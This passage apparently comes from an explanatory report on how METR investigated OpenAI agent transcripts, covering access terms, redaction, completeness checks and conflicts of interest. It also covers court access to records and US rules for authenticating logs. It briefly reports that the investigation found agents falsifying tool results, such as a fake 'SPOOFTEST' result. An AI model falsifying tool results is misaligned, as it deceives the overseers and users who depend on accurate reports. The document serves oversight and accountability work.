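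On August 3, the team asked for broader data but offered to proceed without them if its report could state the limitations clearly. OpenAI chose to proceed without them because collecting everything would have taken substantially longer. It changed course after its own test supported the team's warning that most of the relevant activity was missing. The third visit produced most of the final analysis, including the discovery of falsified tool results. If OpenAI had not invited the team back, the public might never have learned of the falsified results.

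OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The team's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is a useful safeguard, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

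The team had only OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that no critical step had occurred between June 26 and July 6, a period from which the team saw only one transcript. The researchers noticed no sign of redaction. They tested for themselves whether the collection was complete by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them. That test could reveal missing agents, but it would probably not reveal a deleted passage in which an agent posted nothing.

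Even so, Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own investigation was still under way, provided more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, and made its staff available during a busy period. It also raised the outsiders' processing limits and responded to criticism of its data by supplying more. Outsiders could not have reached most of the report's findings from public evidence.

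The researchers also acknowledge that free access creates a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it knew that its report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Refusing payment does not remove this pressure, because investigators who need companies to invite them back still have a reason to soften their criticism.

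A court can order access to records without an invitation, but it may be slower and serve a narrower purpose. In the New York Times case, the order to produce the sample came about six months after the order to preserve logs, and the chats went to the opposing side under restrictions. METR published its findings four weeks after agreeing terms. An authority with a legal right to inspect incident records could have some of a court's power and work as quickly as METR, but only if its staff could analyse millions of log entries.

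### Authentic records in court

A party that offers a log as evidence in a US federal court must show that the log is what the party claims. Since December 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person do this with a written certificate, usually without testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records, such as a web server's access log, generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. The person who certifies a copy typically compares its hash with the original's. The party offering the log must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

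A certificate establishes only that a record is authentic. In an example from the advisory committee that drafted the rules, authenticating a spreadsheet shows that it came from the computer, but the other side can still argue that the information in it is unreliable.

An expert could therefore certify an exact copy of the transcript even though it contains the false result "SPOOFTEST". Similarly, certifying the hosting site's access log would not show whether Mara or her agent made a request under her account.
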